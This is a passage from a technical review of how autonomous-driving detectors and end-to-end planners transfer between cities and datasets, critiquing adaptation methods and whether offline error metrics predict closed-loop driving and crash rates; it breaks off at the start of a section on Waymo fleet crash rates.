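| Trained on | Unadapted | With ST3D and KITTI's average car size |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 22.0 | 76.9 |
| nuScenes | 37.2 | 72.9 |
| Waymo and nuScenes | 39.7 | 77.0 |

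Adding Waymo to nuScenes closed about 6 per cent of the gap, while adapting the pooled detector closed 86 per cent of what remained. Both sources contain large cars, so combining them provides few examples of small ones. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 54.8 instead of 22.0 for what appears to be the same Waymo-trained detector, which would make pooling look harmful.)

The evidence is less certain when one city is held out of a pool. The two planners that Poh and colleagues trained without Pittsburgh lost about 11 points there but less than one point in the other cities, so training on Boston, Las Vegas and Singapore did not make up for the missing city. But much of the loss may come from not having trained on the streets used for testing. In the test with disjoint streets, the training data still included other parts of Pittsburgh, yet one planner scored 13.4 points higher there, and the other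 8.7, when it had trained on the same streets.

*DeepUrban* (2026), which describes a dataset of traffic filmed from the air, reports that training on more locations reduced forecasting errors and that including data from the test area also helped.

Pooling datasets helps most when a company has few local labels. Zhang and colleagues' Voxel-RCNN detector scored 0.0 for cars on nuScenes when trained on 1 per cent of the nuScenes training data, and 4.6 when trained only on KITTI. Training on both with Uni3D raised the score to 28.3. With all the nuScenes data, adding KITTI raised the score by only 2.5 points. Cyclists remained hard to detect, with a score of 1.0 using 1 per cent of the nuScenes data.

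## Driving planners tested city by city, 2025 to 2026

The planners that Poh and colleagues trained without Pittsburgh did worse there, even though they were trained on three other cities. Performance can drop much more when planners are trained in a single city. Published path errors for planners trained in Boston and tested in Singapore range from less than a metre to almost six metres.

Most of these tests use end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into the vehicle's own future path. A network called the backbone converts camera images into features, and a planning head converts the features into a path, typically six points over the next three seconds. Many designs also use the same features to detect objects or draw a map. The planned path can depend on anything in the images, including local details that happen to accompany a manoeuvre in the training city.

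### Boston and Singapore in both directions

*Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) trained planners on either Boston or Singapore, the two nuScenes cities, and tested them in both. Boston had 390 training scenes and 77 test scenes, and Singapore had 310 and 73. The planner was LAW, which also learns to predict how its own features will change as the car moves. Its standard backbone is a Swin Transformer trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

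The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded human path over three seconds. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user.

| | Trained in Boston | Trained in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Path error in Boston | 0.60 m | 1.11 m |
| Path error in Singapore | 5.86 m | 0.87 m |
| Collision rate in Boston | 0.32% | 0.62% |
| Collision rate in Singapore | 6.19% | 0.58% |

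Performance worsened far more in the move to Singapore than in the move to Boston, which roughly doubled both measures. After one second, the Boston-trained planner's path was already 3.55 metres off in Singapore, against 0.28 metres in Boston. Singapore's left-hand traffic, which Naeinian and colleagues point to, is probably not the main cause, because choosing the wrong side of the road would hardly show that soon. The planner seems to have misjudged something more basic, such as the car's speed. An error of 13 km/h would be enough to put it 3.55 metres out after one second.

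One planner can handle both cities. When the team trained LAW on both together, its path error on the combined test set was 0.69 metres, compared with an average of about 0.73 for the two single-city planners, each tested in the city it was trained on. In learning theory terms, the lowest joint error is small, so the Boston-trained planner failed because of what its training data lacked. All the errors measured in training cities are probably somewhat too low, because the standard nuScenes split reuses training streets for testing.

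### What the error ratio mixes together

Naeinian and colleagues summarise each move with an error ratio:

ratio = error in the new city / error in the training city

For the Boston-trained planner, this is 5.86/0.60, or 9.8. But the two errors come from different test sets, and Singapore is harder even for a planner trained there (0.87 metres against 0.60). The ratio is therefore a product of two factors:

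5.86/0.60 = (5.86/0.87) × (0.87/0.60) = 6.7 × 1.45

The factor of 6.7 is the loss from training in the wrong city, measured against a planner trained in the test city. The factor of 1.45 is the difference in difficulty between the two cities, which would exist even if each planner were tested only in the city where it was trained. When the training and test cities are swapped, the difficulty factor is below 1, so the overall ratio understates the loss from training in the wrong city.

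| Move | Path error, published ratio | Path error, against the reference | Collisions, published ratio | Collisions, against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 9.8 | 6.7 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Singapore to Boston | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

In Boston, the Singapore-trained planner collided almost twice as often as a planner trained in Boston, although the published collision ratio of 1.1 suggests that it was about as safe there as in Singapore. The corrected figures still show a large difference between Singapore-to-Boston and Boston-to-Singapore transfer, but a smaller one than the paper reports.

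A planner that is bad everywhere can also score well on this ratio. One version of LAW, trained in Singapore, had a path error of 3.69 metres there and 3.80 metres in Boston, which gives a nearly perfect ratio of 1.03. But its error in Boston was more than three times that of the Swin version, whose ratio was 1.28.

### Pretraining without labels

Naeinian and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether self-supervised backbones, which learn from images without labels, would transfer better. They tried MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image; I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts; and DINOv2, which Englert and colleagues used for segmentation. They used versions pretrained on general images and also pretrained small versions on nuScenes for 100 epochs, with either square or wide images. They then trained LAW with each backbone frozen or adjustable,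 which gave 18 planners. The table shows path errors in metres for some of them.

| Backbone | Boston: trained there | Boston: trained in Singapore | Singapore: trained there | Singapore: trained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, supervised | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 5.86 |
| I-JEPA, general images, adjustable | 0.59 | 5.60 | 0.73 | 3.61 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, square, adjustable | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 3.93 |
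| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide, frozen | 0.79 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 0.95 |
| DINOv2, nuScenes, wide, frozen | 0.92 | 3.83 | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| MAE, nuScenes, wide, adjustable | 0.84 | 2.92 | 1.65 | 3.50 |

After training in Boston, 17 of the 18 had a lower error in Singapore than Swin did, but only two of them had an error below 3.5 metres. After training in Singapore, 15 of the 18 had a higher error in Boston than Swin did. These results do not support a general claim that self-supervised pretraining makes planners transfer better.

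In the headline result, the I-JEPA planner with wide images and a frozen backbone, trained in Boston, had an error of 0.79 metres in Boston and 0.95 in Singapore, a ratio of 1.20, and its collision rate fell. Its error in Singapore was only 9 per cent above that of the Swin planner trained there. But the same I-JEPA design trained in Singapore had an error of 2.50 metres in that city and a collision rate of 3.74 per cent, against 0.49 per cent for the Boston-trained version. Training in a city should not make a planner do far worse there. In Boston, the Singapore-trained version's error was 4.4 times that of the Boston-trained one, but its published ratio is only 1.40 because its error in Singapore was already so high.

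Something other than geography must be affecting these numbers. With square images, the pattern reverses, and the planner transfers perfectly from Singapore to Boston but fails from Boston to Singapore. It is hard to see why image shape should affect which direction works. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the team did not measure variation between runs. The paper's supplement also lists the headline planner's home errors as 1.38 and 4.52 metres, while the main table lists them as 0.79 and 2.50. Several other rows in the supplement's table of home scores repeat cross-city figures, apparently by mistake.

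The pretraining images came from nuScenes, which covers both Boston and Singapore, and the paper does not mention excluding images from the target city. If the backbone trained on Singapore images before the planner trained on Boston, the test is unsupervised domain adaptation, although the paper calls it zero-shot. Pretraining only on Boston images would have ruled this out.

### Four cities in NAVSIM

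Naeinian and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, the benchmark built from nuPlan recordings. They used TransFuser, a planner that combines camera images and lidar. The table gives TransFuser's scores, out of 100, with a supervised backbone. Scores in bold are from tests in the training city.

| Trained in | Training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
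| All four | 100 hours | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
| Las Vegas | 73 hours | **89.2** | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12 hours | 75.3 | **73.3** | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 10 hours | 68.8 | 55.3 | **52.9** | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 6 hours | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | **41.0** |

In Singapore, the planner trained there came last, behind three trained only on right-hand traffic. In Pittsburgh, the local planner scored below those from Las Vegas and Boston. A planner apparently learns too little from 6 or 10 hours of driving for local training to help, so neither local planner is a useful reference. The planner trained on all four cities is a better one, and the losses measured against it are large in every city. A planner trained in Las Vegas scored 14 points below it in Boston, 21 in Pittsburgh and 15 in Singapore. Part of each loss must come from having less training data, particularly for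 the planners trained on the smaller sets.

The paper attributes low scores in Singapore partly to left-hand traffic. These figures are not enough to test that explanation, because even the planner with access to all the data did worst there. The Singapore test set is also small, with 13 recordings and just over an hour of driving.

To compare training cities, the paper averages each planner's scores over the three cities it did not train in. The planner trained in Boston has the highest average, 56.8, and the one trained in Las Vegas averages 55.8. But the Boston planner's average includes Las Vegas, the easiest city, which the Las Vegas planner's average leaves out because it trained there. The Las Vegas planner scored higher than the Boston planner in both Pittsburgh and Singapore, where neither had trained.

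Self-supervised backbones gave mixed results here too. In Latent TransFuser, which has no lidar, a frozen MAE backbone pretrained on square nuScenes images raised the average score in new cities by 3 to 5 points, whichever city the planner trained in. In TransFuser, which uses lidar, the effect depended on the training city. All 12 TransFusers with nuScenes-pretrained backbones that trained in Singapore scored higher there than the supervised version but lower in the American cities, where they averaged between 26 and 44 points compared with its 49.

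### The same move in other studies

Two other teams have moved planners between the nuScenes cities and found much smaller losses in performance. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained SparseDrive on Boston alone. Its path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, tested small versions of SparseDrive and of VAD, another camera-based planner, in both directions. They also continued training the planners with labels from the target city, and the result can serve as a rough reference in place of planners trained there from scratch.

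| Planner | In Singapore, trained in Boston | Reference | In Boston, trained in Singapore | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW with Swin | 5.86 m | 0.87 m | 1.11 m | 0.60 m |
| VAD | 1.25 m | 1.19 m | 1.16 m | 1.11 m |
| SparseDrive, Yasarla | 0.90 m | 0.54 m | 1.01 m | 0.67 m |
| SparseDrive, Fang | 1.06 to 1.32 m | – | – | – |

In Yasarla and colleagues' tests, SparseDrive did 0.36 metres worse in Singapore and 0.34 metres worse in Boston. Naeinian and colleagues call the transfer between these cities "structurally asymmetric", but if the cities themselves caused the asymmetry, other planners should show it too, and SparseDrive barely does. Their own planners also include exceptions, such as the I-JEPA version that did worse in Boston (5.60 metres) than in Singapore (3.61).

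Differences between the planners explain more. LAW and SparseDrive have similar errors when trained on both cities, at 0.69 and 0.65 metres, so these scores don't predict how differently they transfer. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. SparseDrive receives the car's current speed and other motion data as input, which makes a large error in the first second unlikely in any city. VAD lacks this input, and its error in Singapore was a third higher than SparseDrive's. But its error was still far below LAW's 5.86 metres, so a planner can avoid LAW's failure without motion data. VAD and SparseDrive also learn to detect road users and map the road, and this extra supervision may make their features rely more on things that exist in every city. No study has tested this by adding or removing those tasks.

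Training details matter too. In Naeinian and colleagues' tests, changing only the backbone moved LAW's error in Singapore anywhere between 0.95 and 5.87 metres.

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. In one table, Fang and colleagues measure error only at the end points and leave out frames without a full three seconds of future, and SparseDrive's error on ordinary nuScenes images is 1.13 metres. Their usual scoring gives about 0.62 metres. A change in scoring can nearly double the error, a larger increase than Yasarla and colleagues found when they moved SparseDrive to Singapore. Comparing planners from different papers means little unless the papers score them the same way.

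Collision rates are even less reliable. Fang and colleagues report a rate for SparseDrive of 0.01 per cent in Boston and 0.51 per cent in Holland Village. That is a 51-fold increase as an error ratio, but one or two frames could account for the Boston figure. In a small set of Singapore scenes with close interactions between vehicles, the path error was only 0.84 metres but the collision rate was 1.15 per cent, so a planner can stay near the human path on average and still be dangerous where other cars are close.

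### Updating a planner as it drives

The method that Fang and colleagues propose, P²-TTA, is a form of test-time adaptation. Like T4P for forecasts, it learns from what happened after a prediction. At each new frame, it does the following:

1. Compare the position that the planner predicted one frame earlier with the car's position now. The squared distance is the planning loss.
2. Calculate how unsure the planner is about the objects it detects. A detection with probability q adds −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1.
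3. Adjust a few weights to reduce the sum of both. In SparseDrive, these are 7,680 scale and offset values in the normalization layers, out of 86 million weights.
4. Keep each value within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values.
5. Repeat the earlier prediction with the new weights. Accept the change only if the planning loss has fallen, and otherwise restore the old weights.

The weights return to their original values at the start of each scene. An update takes about 18 milliseconds for SparseDrive. The table shows the results for the Boston-trained planner.

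| District | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 → 1.25 m | 0.51 → 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 → 0.90 m | 0.45 → 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 → 0.98 m | 0.10 → 0.06% |

Path errors in Singapore fell by 5 to 15 per cent. On familiar, undisturbed images, the method reduced the errors of five planners by an average of only 1.9 per cent, so most of the gain in Singapore seems to come from adapting to the place. The paper reports that the method recovered between 10 and 36 per cent of the lost accuracy, with the Boston score as the target. This figure has the same flaw as the error ratio, because without a planner trained in Singapore there is no way to tell how much of the loss was recoverable.

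Both losses are needed. In a test with heavy image noise on UniAD, another end-to-end planner, the planning loss alone improved the path but slightly raised the collision rate, while the uncertainty loss alone reduced collisions but barely changed the path. Using both losses improved the path and reduced collisions.

The nuScenes test makes the method's task easier than real driving. A human drove the recorded car, so the planner can learn from its actual position what a competent driver did. When the planner is in control, the car goes roughly where the plan sent it, so its position will match the plan even if the plan was poor. Fang and colleagues also tested five planners in a simulator where the planner steers. The driving score improved for all five, but the test covered ten routes with image noise and no change of city. For some planners, the team reported the best of several configurations.

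### RoCA: comparing a scene with known ones

RoCA, by Yasarla and colleagues, uses a stored set of typical situations. A planner such as SparseDrive summarises its own car's situation, and that of each nearby vehicle, as a list of numbers called a token. RoCA learns 112 groups of 64 reference tokens, with each token paired with a path from recorded human driving. Forty-eight of the groups describe the planner's own car, with 16 each for turning left, turning right and going straight.

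For a new token e, RoCA first chooses a group. It then predicts a path with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between known examples and estimates its own uncertainty:

path = w̄ + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ W

variance = κ(e) − κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ κ(e, B)ᵀ + noise

Here w̄ is the group's average path, B are its reference tokens and W are their paths minus the average. The function κ measures similarity and is 1 for identical tokens. Suppose a group has only two reference tokens, which have no similarity to each other, and their paths end 18 and 22 metres ahead. The average is 20, and the values in W are −2 and +2. If a new scene has similarities of 0.1 and 0.8 to them, the predicted end point is 20 − 0.2 + 1.6, or 21.4 metres, and the variance without noise is 1 − 0.01 − 0.64, or 0.35. For a less familiar scene, with similarities of 0.1 and 0.2, the prediction is 20.2 metres and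 the variance is 0.95. When no reference token closely matches the scene, RoCA predicts a path close to the group's average, and the high variance indicates that the scene is unfamiliar.

During training in the source city, the ordinary planner learns from these predictions, so it can then run without the extra module. In a new city without labels, the predictions serve as pseudo-labels. The training loss divides each error by its variance, which gives uncertain cases less weight, although according to the paper it gives them more.

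The table shows path errors in metres.

| Planner and move | Unadapted | RoCA in source training only | RoCA with unlabelled target data | Ordinary training with target labels | RoCA with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, to Singapore | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| VAD, to Boston | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| SparseDrive, to Singapore | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
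| SparseDrive, to Boston | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

RoCA narrowed the gap between SparseDrive's performance in a new city and its performance after ordinary training with labels from that city. In the two cities tested, it closed 31 and 37 per cent of the gap without any data from the target city, and 54 and 95 per cent with unlabelled data from it. These substantial gains seem specific to new places, since RoCA's training reduced SparseDrive's error by about 13 per cent in each new city but by only 3 per cent when the planner trained and tested on both cities.

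The VAD results are less convincing. RoCA without labels from the target city beat ordinary training with them, but the ordinary training barely worked. It left errors of 1.19 and 1.11 metres, whereas the same planner trained on both cities from the start averaged 0.91 metres across them. RoCA also improved VAD by 16 per cent in familiar cities, more than in either new city, so it may simply be a better way to train VAD in general.

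The variance can also help choose which samples to label. Yasarla and colleagues used RoCA to adapt SparseDrive to Singapore with labels for 5 per cent of the local training data. The error was 0.67 metres when they labelled the most uncertain samples and 0.71 metres when they chose samples at random. With 15 per cent labelled, the errors were 0.56 and 0.63 metres. In the slides for a later conference talk, *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2026) reported that the method raised the driving score of the planner ORION from 77.7 to 80.4 in closed-loop tests on the Bench2Drive simulator.

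### CityGen: Singapore's roads with Boston's looks

Another approach is to change the training images. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to produce pictures that look like the target city but keep the source city's labels. Its benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, uses all the nuScenes scenes from Singapore for training and those from Boston for testing.

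For each Singapore scene, CityGen projects the lane lines and labelled 3D boxes into every camera view. These outlines guide each generation step, so the roads and vehicles stay in their labelled positions. The appearance comes from unlabelled Boston video, which a vision-language model describes in captions. CityGen can then generate many images from a single layout, with different light, vegetation and buildings. The downstream models train first on the generated images, then on real Singapore images.

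The mAP for 3D detection in Boston rose from 10.2 to 13.1, and one IoU score for segmentation of the scene from above rose from 43.5 to 50.8. The planner, UniAD, reached a path error of 0.98 metres and a collision rate of 0.35 per cent. Qian and colleagues describe this as better than training on Singapore alone, but a smaller gain than in the other tasks. For comparison, Fang and colleagues list a path error of 0.94 metres for a UniAD trained and tested on both cities.

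Boston's appearance accounts for most of the improvement. When the team replaced the Boston captions with ones from Singapore, the planner's error rose to 1.17 metres. Detection fell to 11.2 and segmentation to 46.1, and each kept a little over a third of its gain. That remaining gain presumably comes from training on more varied images of any kind.

CityGen needs video from Boston, so its results belong with unsupervised domain adaptation, even though the benchmark's description calls the city "entirely unseen". The method changes a Singapore scene's appearance, for example by adding Boston's brick and trees, but keeps the road layout and driving behaviour. Cars in the generated scene still drive on the left, and the planner still learns to copy the path a driver took in Singapore. This may be why planning gained less than segmentation.

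### NOMAD: practising on the new city's map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences in layout and behaviour between cities, but not in appearance. Its method, NOMAD, needs the target city's lane map, speed limits and rough traffic density, but no recorded drives. The planner that NOMAD trains is given the surrounding lanes and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, rather than having to infer them from sensor data, so it is not end-to-end in the sense used above.

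The team first trains a planner to imitate human drivers in the source city. It then places copies of the planner on sections of the target city's map, with random starting points and goals, and trains them by having them drive in traffic with each other. Each copy earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. All the copies share one set of weights, so the planner learns from every copy's experience.

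With such a simple reward, the cars could learn to reach their goals in ways no human would drive. A penalty therefore keeps the new planner π close to the imitating one, π⁰:

penalty = λ × the average of Σ π⁰(a) log(π⁰(a)/π(a)), summed over the possible actions a

Suppose π⁰ keeps right at a junction with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3. If the new planner keeps right with probability 0.1, the sum is 1.03. If that probability falls to 0.01, the sum rises to 2.62. The planner can change its behavior where the new map rewards the change, but dropping a behavior completely brings a large penalty. The reward has no term for driving on the correct side, so the planner has to learn that from the lanes, the starting points and the cars it would otherwise hit.

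Wang and colleagues tested NOMAD in a closed loop on nuPlan, using 25,600 training scenarios per city and 800 recorded scenarios for testing. Without adaptation, a planner trained on Boston reached its goal in 42 per cent of the Singapore scenarios. After training on Singapore's map, it reached its goal in over 90 per cent. Its realism score also rose, from 0.679 to about 0.765. This score compares speeds, distances between cars and road departures with those of human drivers in Singapore.

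The large gain suggests that a planner trained in Boston can learn much of what it lacks in Singapore from the city's map. This fits the result of Li and colleagues, whose planner improved in an unfamiliar park after they altered only the road geometry in its training scenes. The practice sessions don't reflect local customs, such as how people in Singapore merge or give way, because the other cars are copies of a planner that learned from Boston's drivers.

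Choosing the final planner is also difficult. Practice produces a series of versions, some better at reaching goals and others more realistic, and NOMAD leaves the choice to the company. The realism score requires recordings of human drivers in the target city, which a company using the method would not have.

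## Whether an offline loss predicts danger on the road

A lower score in a new city means a model is more likely to crash there only if four assumptions hold. The errors must involve things that affect the drive, the planner must drive worse because of them, and the worse driving must lead to crashes that neither other drivers nor the car's own safeguards prevent. The system on the road must also resemble the model that was tested. Simulator experiments have tested the first two assumptions, and the crash records of robotaxi fleets bear on the other two.

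### Equal scores for unequal mistakes

Average precision counts every object in a class equally. Suppose a test contains ten cars and ten pedestrians, and two detectors make one mistake each. The first draws a badly fitting, low-confidence box around a parked car 60 metres away. The second misses a pedestrian stepping off the kerb 10 metres ahead. Each detector has an AP of 90 for one class and 100 for the other, so both have an mAP of 95, but only the second mistake is likely to hurt anyone.

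Average path error can similarly hide a large error in a single scene. A planner that is 0.5 metres off in each of 100 scenes has the same average error as one that is 0.2 metres off in 99 scenes and 30.2 metres off in the last. The average also ignores the direction of an error. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that a wrong move into the left lane can have the same distance error as one into the right lane, even if only one of the lanes has a car in it.

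Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change a driving plan. They trained a neural planner on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. It receives map features and the objects detected over the last two seconds, and divides the area around the car into squares 30 centimetres wide. For each moment in the next four seconds or so, it gives the probability that the car will be in each square. The planner runs once with the true objects, which gives the probabilities P, and once with the detector's objects, which gives Q. The score, called PKL, compares them with the same formula as NOMAD's penalty, summed over all squares x and times t:

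PKL = Σ P(x, t) log(P(x, t)/Q(x, t))

In a simplified case with a single moment, the planner stops before a crossing with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and PKL is 1.15. If it instead gets the distant parked car wrong and the probabilities stay the same, PKL is 0.

Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the labels of nuScenes scenes to simulate missed detections. PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, whereas the standard nuScenes detection score hardly depended on distance or speed. In scenes where PKL disagreed with standard metrics, people agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time.

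Human agreement is weaker evidence than driving results. PKL also depends on the quality of its planner, whose most probable position was on average 1.27 metres from the true one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that such scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. In cross-city tests, a planner trained in Boston may itself react wrongly in Singapore, so a worse score there could come from either the detector or the planner.

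### Detection scores and simulated collisions

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether detection scores predict how well a car drives. They ran each of 16 lidar detectors with the same planner, tracker and controls on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulator supplied the position of the lane and the state of the traffic lights.

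The CARLA driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The table shows how strongly each offline measure correlated with that score and with the number of collisions. With the sign ignored, a correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
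|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the end of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Plain average precision (AP) predicted collisions well, even though it gives every car the same weight. Giving nearby objects more weight raised AP's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, because the weighted metric favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

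The metrics in the last two rows compare the paths planned with true and with detected objects, much as Philion and colleagues did, but these metrics predicted collisions less well than AP. One possible reason is that a distance between paths does not distinguish braking too early from braking too late. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself, so their result raises doubts about the general idea but does not refute PKL.

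Their comparison also bears on the wrong-sized boxes that make detectors lose most of their AP between Germany and the United States. Even without its extra quality measures, the nuScenes score, which matches boxes by their centres, correlated slightly better with driving performance than AP did (0.82 against 0.80). If planning depends more on a car's position than on its exact size, the drop in AP overstates the danger, but a difference of 0.02 among 16 detectors is much too small to establish that position matters more.

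The high correlations may not carry over to a test in a new city. Schreier and colleagues calculated the offline scores from the same drives in which they counted collisions, whereas a cross-city test uses recordings of another driver. Half of their 16 detectors were versions saved midway through training, which makes the group easier to rank than 16 fully trained detectors would be. The routes covered six simulated towns, but the study averaged the results across them and did not test whether a drop in AP from one town to another predicts more collisions.

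### Forecasts change what happens next

In a recorded dataset, other road users do the same thing whatever the model predicts. On the road, a prediction affects what the car does, which affects how others nearby behave. If the model predicts that a van will give way, the car moves forward and the van may well stop. If it predicts that the van will keep going, the car waits and the van drives on. Either prediction can come true, but a recording contains only one of these outcomes.

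*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu et al., 2023) trained forecasters on data from the SUMMIT simulator and tested eight of them there, each with two planners. The simpler planner, RVO, avoids the predicted paths over a short time window. The other, DESPOT, accounts for uncertainty and interaction. In each experiment, the car drove 50 short routes with each forecaster. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness, with safety based on how often the car came within a metre of another road user.

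Average error on the recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance. With the DESPOT planner, cars tended to drive better when their forecasters had larger errors, though the team rejects that trend as implausible. Counting only the closest of several predicted paths, as most cross-city studies do, improved the correlation but did not make it reliable. When the team measured the same average error during the simulated drives, it correlated strongly with performance for both planners. They attribute most of the mismatch (77 per cent with RVO and 70 per cent with DESPOT) to the way a car's own behaviour changes the traffic around it.

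Computing time also affected driving performance. A rule that every road user keeps its current velocity takes about a millisecond to run, while the neural network LaneGCN takes 24 milliseconds. With the DESPOT planner running in real time, the constant-velocity rule had a driving score of 0.753 and LaneGCN 0.637. When the simulator ran at a thirtieth of real speed, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742, so most of LaneGCN's disadvantage came from its slowness. Methods such as T4P, which update a forecaster while the car drives, also use extra computing time, so a lower error in a new city may not be worth the delay.

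These results weaken the case that a larger forecasting error means worse driving, but they don't show that losing accuracy between cities is harmless. Tran and colleagues compared different designs that all trained and drove in the same simulated world. When a single design loses accuracy after a move, its prediction speed stays the same and only its errors change. The team drew routes at random from four real-world maps and did not compare the maps with each other. They counted near approaches instead of collisions because the DESPOT planner rarely caused a collision.

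### Planners with the same error

Planners offer the most direct comparison between offline loss and driving, because the same model can both predict a recorded action and steer. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator to choose a steering angle from camera images, while an expert program controlled the speed. All the training data came from one town, Town 1. The team tested the networks at several stages of training, in Town 1 and in Town 2, which had different streets and a kind of weather the training data lacked. Each test had 25 trips.

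In Town 2, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was 0.39. This figure excludes the half of the models with the largest errors, and narrowing the range of errors usually lowers a correlation. Even so, steering error only weakly predicted how many trips the remaining models completed.

Recordings of a competent driver lack the unfamiliar views that follow a planner's first mistake. Codevilla and colleagues therefore added test images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, each paired with the steering the expert would have used. This raised the correlation to 0.77. Disturbing the expert's steering instead, so that the recordings included recoveries, raised it to 0.54.

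Theirs is also the only correlation study discussed here that tests the same models in two places. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Steering error, Town 1 | Steering error, Town 2 | Trips completed, Town 1 | Trips completed, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, no disturbances | 0.0007 | 0.0066 | 84% | 4% |
| Training balanced across steering angles | 0.0011 | 0.0066 | 92% | 56% |
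| Trained on absolute error | 0.0012 | 0.0061 | 96% | 52% |
| Three cameras, no disturbances | 0.0004 | 0.0086 | 84% | 8% |

The first two models had the same error in Town 2, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14. The model with the lowest error in Town 1 was among the worst at driving in Town 2.

Even so, all 15 models for which the paper gives detailed results had larger errors and completed fewer trips in Town 2. Seven had a steering error above 0.008 there, and none of those completed more than 12 per cent of its trips. The other eight completed between 4 and 56 per cent. In this small sample, a large error reliably meant bad driving, but a small one did not rule it out.

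Because the weather changed along with the town, the drop does not measure the effect of new streets alone. The study also has no models trained in Town 2, so some of the drop may come from Town 2 being harder to drive in.

### Newer closed-loop comparisons

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with 82 versions of TransFuser on the same 36 CARLA routes that Schreier and colleagues used. The versions differed in their networks, sensors and length of training, and the team impaired some by switching off random parts of the network during the test. One of the measures that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues in 2018 was the share of frames in which a model picks the wrong option out of left, straight and right. Its correlation with trips completed was 0.65 in that study, but its correlation with the driving score was only 0.22 in the new one. The best older measure reached about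 0.61.

Their own measure gives more weight to errors where the model is unsure. They run the network several times on each image with random parts switched off, calculate the variance u of its outputs, and multiply the error by u raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, an error at a junction where u is 0.04 counts 400 times as much as an equal error on an open road where u is 0.0001. The correlation was 0.69, or 0.80 when the variance came from separately trained networks. The measure combines several errors with optimised weights, so these correlations may be too high if the team tuned the weights on the same 82 models.

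The team also drove small remote-controlled vehicles. The new measure did best in staged tests with traffic lights and crossing obstacles, but the plain error in steering and speed correlated better with the driving score on a longer outdoor route.

Scores based on simulating a plan's consequences predict closed-loop results better than scores based on distance from a recorded path. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that its score correlated with closed-loop results more strongly than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The correlation was higher for 4-second closed-loop drives than for 15-second ones, so the score seems to predict the next few seconds better than a longer drive. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) approximates an 8-second drive with two 4-second stages and also reports a strong correlation with closed-loop scores.

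*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The part of the NAVSIM score that measures progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with Bench2Drive results. The correlation for the collision part was only 0.45, and with eight planners, a rank correlation below about 0.74 could easily be due to chance. According to the study, very cautious planners rank high on NAVSIM but lose points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time. The Bench2Drive score rewards progress as well as safety, so the 0.90 does not measure how well NAVSIM predicts crashes.

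Good planners can still rank differently on offline error than on driving. In *DriveE2E* (2025), VAD had the smallest path error of five planners, but UniAD drove best, completing 47 per cent of its routes. The planner with the largest path error also drove worst, which fits the pattern in Town 2.

### Crash rates in five areas

Fleet records show how complete systems behave in traffic. Waymo publishes crash rates for each area it serves, alongside estimates for human drivers on similar streets. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

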